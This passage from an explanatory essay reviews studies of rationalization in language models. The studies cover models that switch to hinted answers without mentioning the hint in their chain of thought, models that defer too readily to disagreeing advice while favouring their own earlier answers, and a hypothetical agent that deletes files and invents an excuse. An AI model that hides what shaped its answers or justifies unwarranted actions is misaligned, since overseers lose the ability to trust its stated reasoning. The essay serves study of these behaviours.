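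But the answer key guarantees that every conclusion the model trains on is true. If the same model trained on justifications of its own unchecked answers to the five-option questions, 48 percent of the conclusions it learned to defend would be false. An agent that explains why it deleted a file also has no answer key, and finding a plausible reason for the deletion hardly shows that the deletion was right.

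Later researchers have not always kept STaR's step of reasoning backward from the correct answer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes STaR as training only on reasoning that reached the right answer unaided. Self-distillation methods keep a similar step when the teacher sees a verified solution. Zelikman and colleagues also suggested using a majority vote where there is no answer key, but that would give up the protection the key provides.

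The training changed GPT-J's weights, so what it learned lasted. Zelikman and colleagues show that keeping only successful reasoning is roughly equivalent to rewarding right answers, so something like reward produced the change. However, the model became better at answering questions, and the experiment did not measure what the model favoured.

### Reasoning towards a suggested answer

Researchers look for omissions in language models' stated reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint and once without. If the model switches to the hinted option but never mentions the hint in its chain of thought, it has left out something that affected its answer.

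Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of rationalization inside three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They gave the models questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense, with three kinds of hint. The first was a statement that an expert favoured a particular option. The second was a tag in the question's formatting that marked an option as correct. For the third, the researchers inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning.

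The inserted answers caused the most switches, and the tags caused the fewest. An inserted answer puts the model in much the same position as the people in the choice blindness experiments. The models also switched more often on commonsense questions than on algebra, where it is harder to make a wrong answer look right.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, small programs used to predict something about a model from its internal activity. They left out cases in which a keyword search found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could already predict to some extent whether it would switch to the hinted option. Given one case where the model would switch and one where it would not, the probes ranked the two correctly 65 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint, compared with 50 percent for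 guessing.

The researchers compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the whole chain of thought and judged whether the hint had caused the answer. Probes applied before the chain of thought did about as well as GPT-5-nano at telling answers that had switched to match the hint from ones that would have matched it anyway. Probes applied at the end of the chain of thought did better, though only slightly for Llama.

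Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had pointed to. When Qwen answered general knowledge questions that came with an expert's suggestion, these probes were right 99 percent of the time at the start of the chain of thought. Their accuracy fell in the middle of the chain to close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, then rose to 95 percent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

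These results fit the idea that the model settles on an answer early and then writes a defence of it, but they don't establish it. The early probes might partly be detecting how unsure the model is about the question, since an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features the probes rely on, or whether those features cause the switch.

Whether this counts as motivated reasoning is also debatable. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of one may be acting sensibly, except that its explanation doesn't mention the expert. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoning starts from a wish about the outcome, and the experiment doesn't show that the models had any preference for the hinted option apart from the hint's influence.

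Even without a hint, models can also justify answers they have no good basis for. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite a 2025 paper by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models sometimes write coherent arguments for answers that contradict each other. But in a study of multi-step arithmetic problems from the same year, Keito Kudo and colleagues found that the point at which a model forms its answer can depend on the task, and that some chains of thought seem to build up to the answer gradually rather than justify one already chosen.

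Imitation is the most natural explanation for motivated reasoning when researchers give the model an identity. In another 2025 paper, Saloni Dash and colleagues report human-like motivated reasoning in models assigned personas. A model told to answer as a loyal supporter of a political party would play the part badly if it weighed the evidence fairly. To show that the bias is more than role-play, researchers would have to find that it continued in a new conversation without the persona.

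Howe and Carroll provide stronger evidence for the role of reward. They found that models trained towards a behaviour go on to justify it when later instructions conflict with it. The hint experiments can't separate the effects of reward from those of imitation, because all three models had already learned from human writing and been trained further as assistants. The hint experiments do rule out a lasting change of values as the cause, since each model had the same weights with and without the hint and kept no memory between runs.

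### Standing by an earlier answer

The Harmon-Joneses think people rationalize in order to stick to their decisions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models stick to theirs. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then gave it each question again, with advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

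The researchers first recorded how confident Gemma was in its answer, using the probabilities it gave the two options. Gemma then had no memory of the answer unless they displayed it. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they tend to remember what they have just answered.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also made the model more confident. With blank advice, its final confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden but 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, although the model had received no new information about the city.

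Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this. One was that the model had just copied its earlier answer regardless of the question. To check, they gave it an easy task, picking the even one of two numbers, and in some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time and its own answers only 8.8 percent of the time, so it was not just copying.

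The other two explanations were that a model relies more on text in its context than on what it learned in training, and that it favours an answer because it produced that answer itself. To test the first, the researchers invented cities and supplied all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the model's context as well as the answer. To test the second, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size.

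| Experiment | Changed answer when it was hidden | Changed answer when it was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes supplied | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma's preference for its own answer persisted when all the facts were in the prompt, but disappeared when the answer seemed to come from another model. This is hard to explain as sensible learning. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model may treat its own answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it, much as Bem thought people treat their own behaviour. But another model's answer should be at least as informative, because it comes from a separate attempt at the question, and Gemma gave it no detectable weight.

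Gemma was also far too sensitive to disagreement. Suppose it is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, on average. A drop of that size would take it from 80 to about 37 percent, so it would switch. It even deferred to advice no better than a coin toss. If an adviser with 50 percent accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 77 percent.

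Showing the model its own answer partly offset this. When the advice disagreed and the answer was visible, the model switched 39 percent of the time, and its final confidence in the answer was about 9 points too high. When the answer was hidden, it switched 85 percent of the time, and its confidence was about 30 points too low. Favouring its own answer therefore brought the model closer to the right level of confidence when the advice disagreed, just as optimism can make up for impatience in Bénabou and Tirole's student. Without disagreement, favouring its own answer only made the model overconfident.

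That possible benefit differs from the one the Harmon-Joneses propose, because the model had no plan to carry out. A test of their account would need a long task in which an agent could lose time by wavering. Researchers could hide the agent's earlier decisions or attribute them to another agent, then compare how much of the task it finished with and without these changes.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview preferred their own earlier answers when those answers were visible. They suggest that training on human approval may have made models too ready to defer to others, and propose testing models without this training. Such training could explain the oversensitivity to criticism, while the models' preference for their own answers might come from text in which people usually stand by what they have said until someone objects. Neither result involves a lasting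 change, since the preference depended on the first answer being visible to the model.

### An essay about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (PNAS, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran, Harmon-Jones and colleagues adapted the classic essay experiments for GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia. Before the ratings, they told it that this was an unrelated task and that it should answer from its broad knowledge, not from the essay.

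In the first study, with 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin much more favourably after praising him and much less favourably after criticizing him. The second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether the model had a choice. In half of them, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the rest, they told it that it was free to choose, but that they already had plenty of one kind of essay, so the other would be more useful.

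| Essay | Change in rating when ordered to write | Change in rating when offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, between these ratings and those that followed an essay on the normal distribution written under the same instructions. Offering GPT-4o a choice made the shifts about a third larger. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate them. Differences in quality did not account for the effect of choice.

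The researchers expect earlier text to influence a model's later answers, and accept that this may explain why the ratings moved even when GPT-4o had no choice. They argue that this influence doesn't explain why choice mattered, and conclude that the model has something that functions like a human sense of self. They think this is most likely a form of mimicry, and that the results don't suggest consciousness or free will.

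Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model does depends on the text in front of it, so a sense of self is not an alternative to explaining its behavior by that text. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations the essay came from the user rather than the model. The ratings shifted in the direction of the essay in both cases. A person who reads someone else's essay has done nothing that she needs to justify, so dissonance isn't needed to explain the shift that follows a user's essay.

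In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues respond that they had described the behaviour as mimicry from the start, and present new data that they say invalidate the criticism. Cummins and colleagues also leave the effect of choice unexplained, because they repeated only the study that did not vary it. They do point out that small changes in a prompt can have large and arbitrary effects on what a model writes. A prompt that gives an order differs from one that offers a choice in tone and content as well as in freedom, so researchers would need to test many wordings of each to find out whether freedom explains the effect.

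The direction of the shifts also fits poorly with dissonance theory, which predicts a change only when people act against their opinions. In some of its answers, GPT-4o called Putin a slightly to somewhat bad leader. If that was its usual view, writing an essay criticizing him did not conflict with it, yet its ratings of him still fell. Self-perception theory explains this better, as does the simpler idea that a model tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text.

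In the large replication with students, feeling free to refuse made no difference to how much opinions changed. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people described in decades of psychology papers than like these students, who took part in the best test of the effect. One might expect this if GPT-4o had learned the pattern from writing about people, including writing about dissonance.

### Simulated participants

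If imitating human text were enough to produce the classic results, other language models should produce them too. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in three well-known experiments. In one version, the model simply acted as the character. In others, it first answered a series of questions based on a psychological theory. In the version based on Festinger's theory, for example, the model looked for conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, then chose a way to resolve them.

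One experiment used Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task, with the payments raised from $1 and $20 to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. The table gives the average rating of how enjoyable the task was, on a scale from −5 to 5.

| Condition | People in 1959 | Plain Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 with Festinger's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment to praise the task | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Large payment to praise the task | −0.05 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
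| Not asked to praise it | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Plain Gemma 2 did not reproduce the original pattern. Its characters rated the task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher after agreeing to praise it, whatever the payment, so Matyas and colleagues go too far in describing it as showing no attitude change at all. This resembles Cummins and colleagues' finding that favourable essays led to favourable ratings without any sign that the model had something to justify.

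The versions with a theory did reproduce the pattern, but this is weak evidence that language models experience anything like dissonance. The researchers adjusted the simulations until these versions produced the known results, and they told the Festinger version that people usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it. They also had to give characters memories of finding the task tedious, because many characters had turned the task into a meditation exercise.

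The failure of plain Gemma 2 counts against the simplest imitation explanation, that any model trained on human writing would rationalize as people do. It doesn't count against imitation in GPT-4o, which is more capable and was answering as itself rather than playing a character. Researchers could compare the two more directly by giving both models the Putin essays and also testing versions of each that had not yet been trained with reward.

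### Looking for a change that lasts

The essay experiment was not designed to find lasting changes. Lehr and colleagues had ChatGPT write each essay in a separate conversation, and at least in their first study they turned off its memory of earlier conversations. This kept the conditions from contaminating each other, but it also kept an essay praising Putin from affecting later conversations.

Shao and colleagues' coding agent kept notes that affected its work on later tasks, but the notes were summaries of strategies, not excuses. An experiment on rationalization would have to separate the effect of an agent's reasons from the effect of its actions.

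Suppose a language model agent deletes old files to free up disk space and explains that nobody needs a file they haven't opened for a year. Researchers could train one copy of the model on many such actions with their explanations, and another on the same actions alone. They would then give both copies new tasks, with none of the earlier text in the prompt, where the excuse would apply but the original action would not. For example, they could ask each copy to tidy an archive of family letters that nobody has read for years.

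If both copies treated the letters the same way, the explanations would have added nothing to what the model learned from its actions. If only the copy trained on explanations threw the letters away, its excuse would have become a reason it acts on, as Roskies thinks can happen in people. A third copy could train on the same explanations attributed to another agent. If it threw the letters away as often as the copy trained on its own explanations, the model would have learned from the argument itself, regardless of whose behaviour the argument excused.
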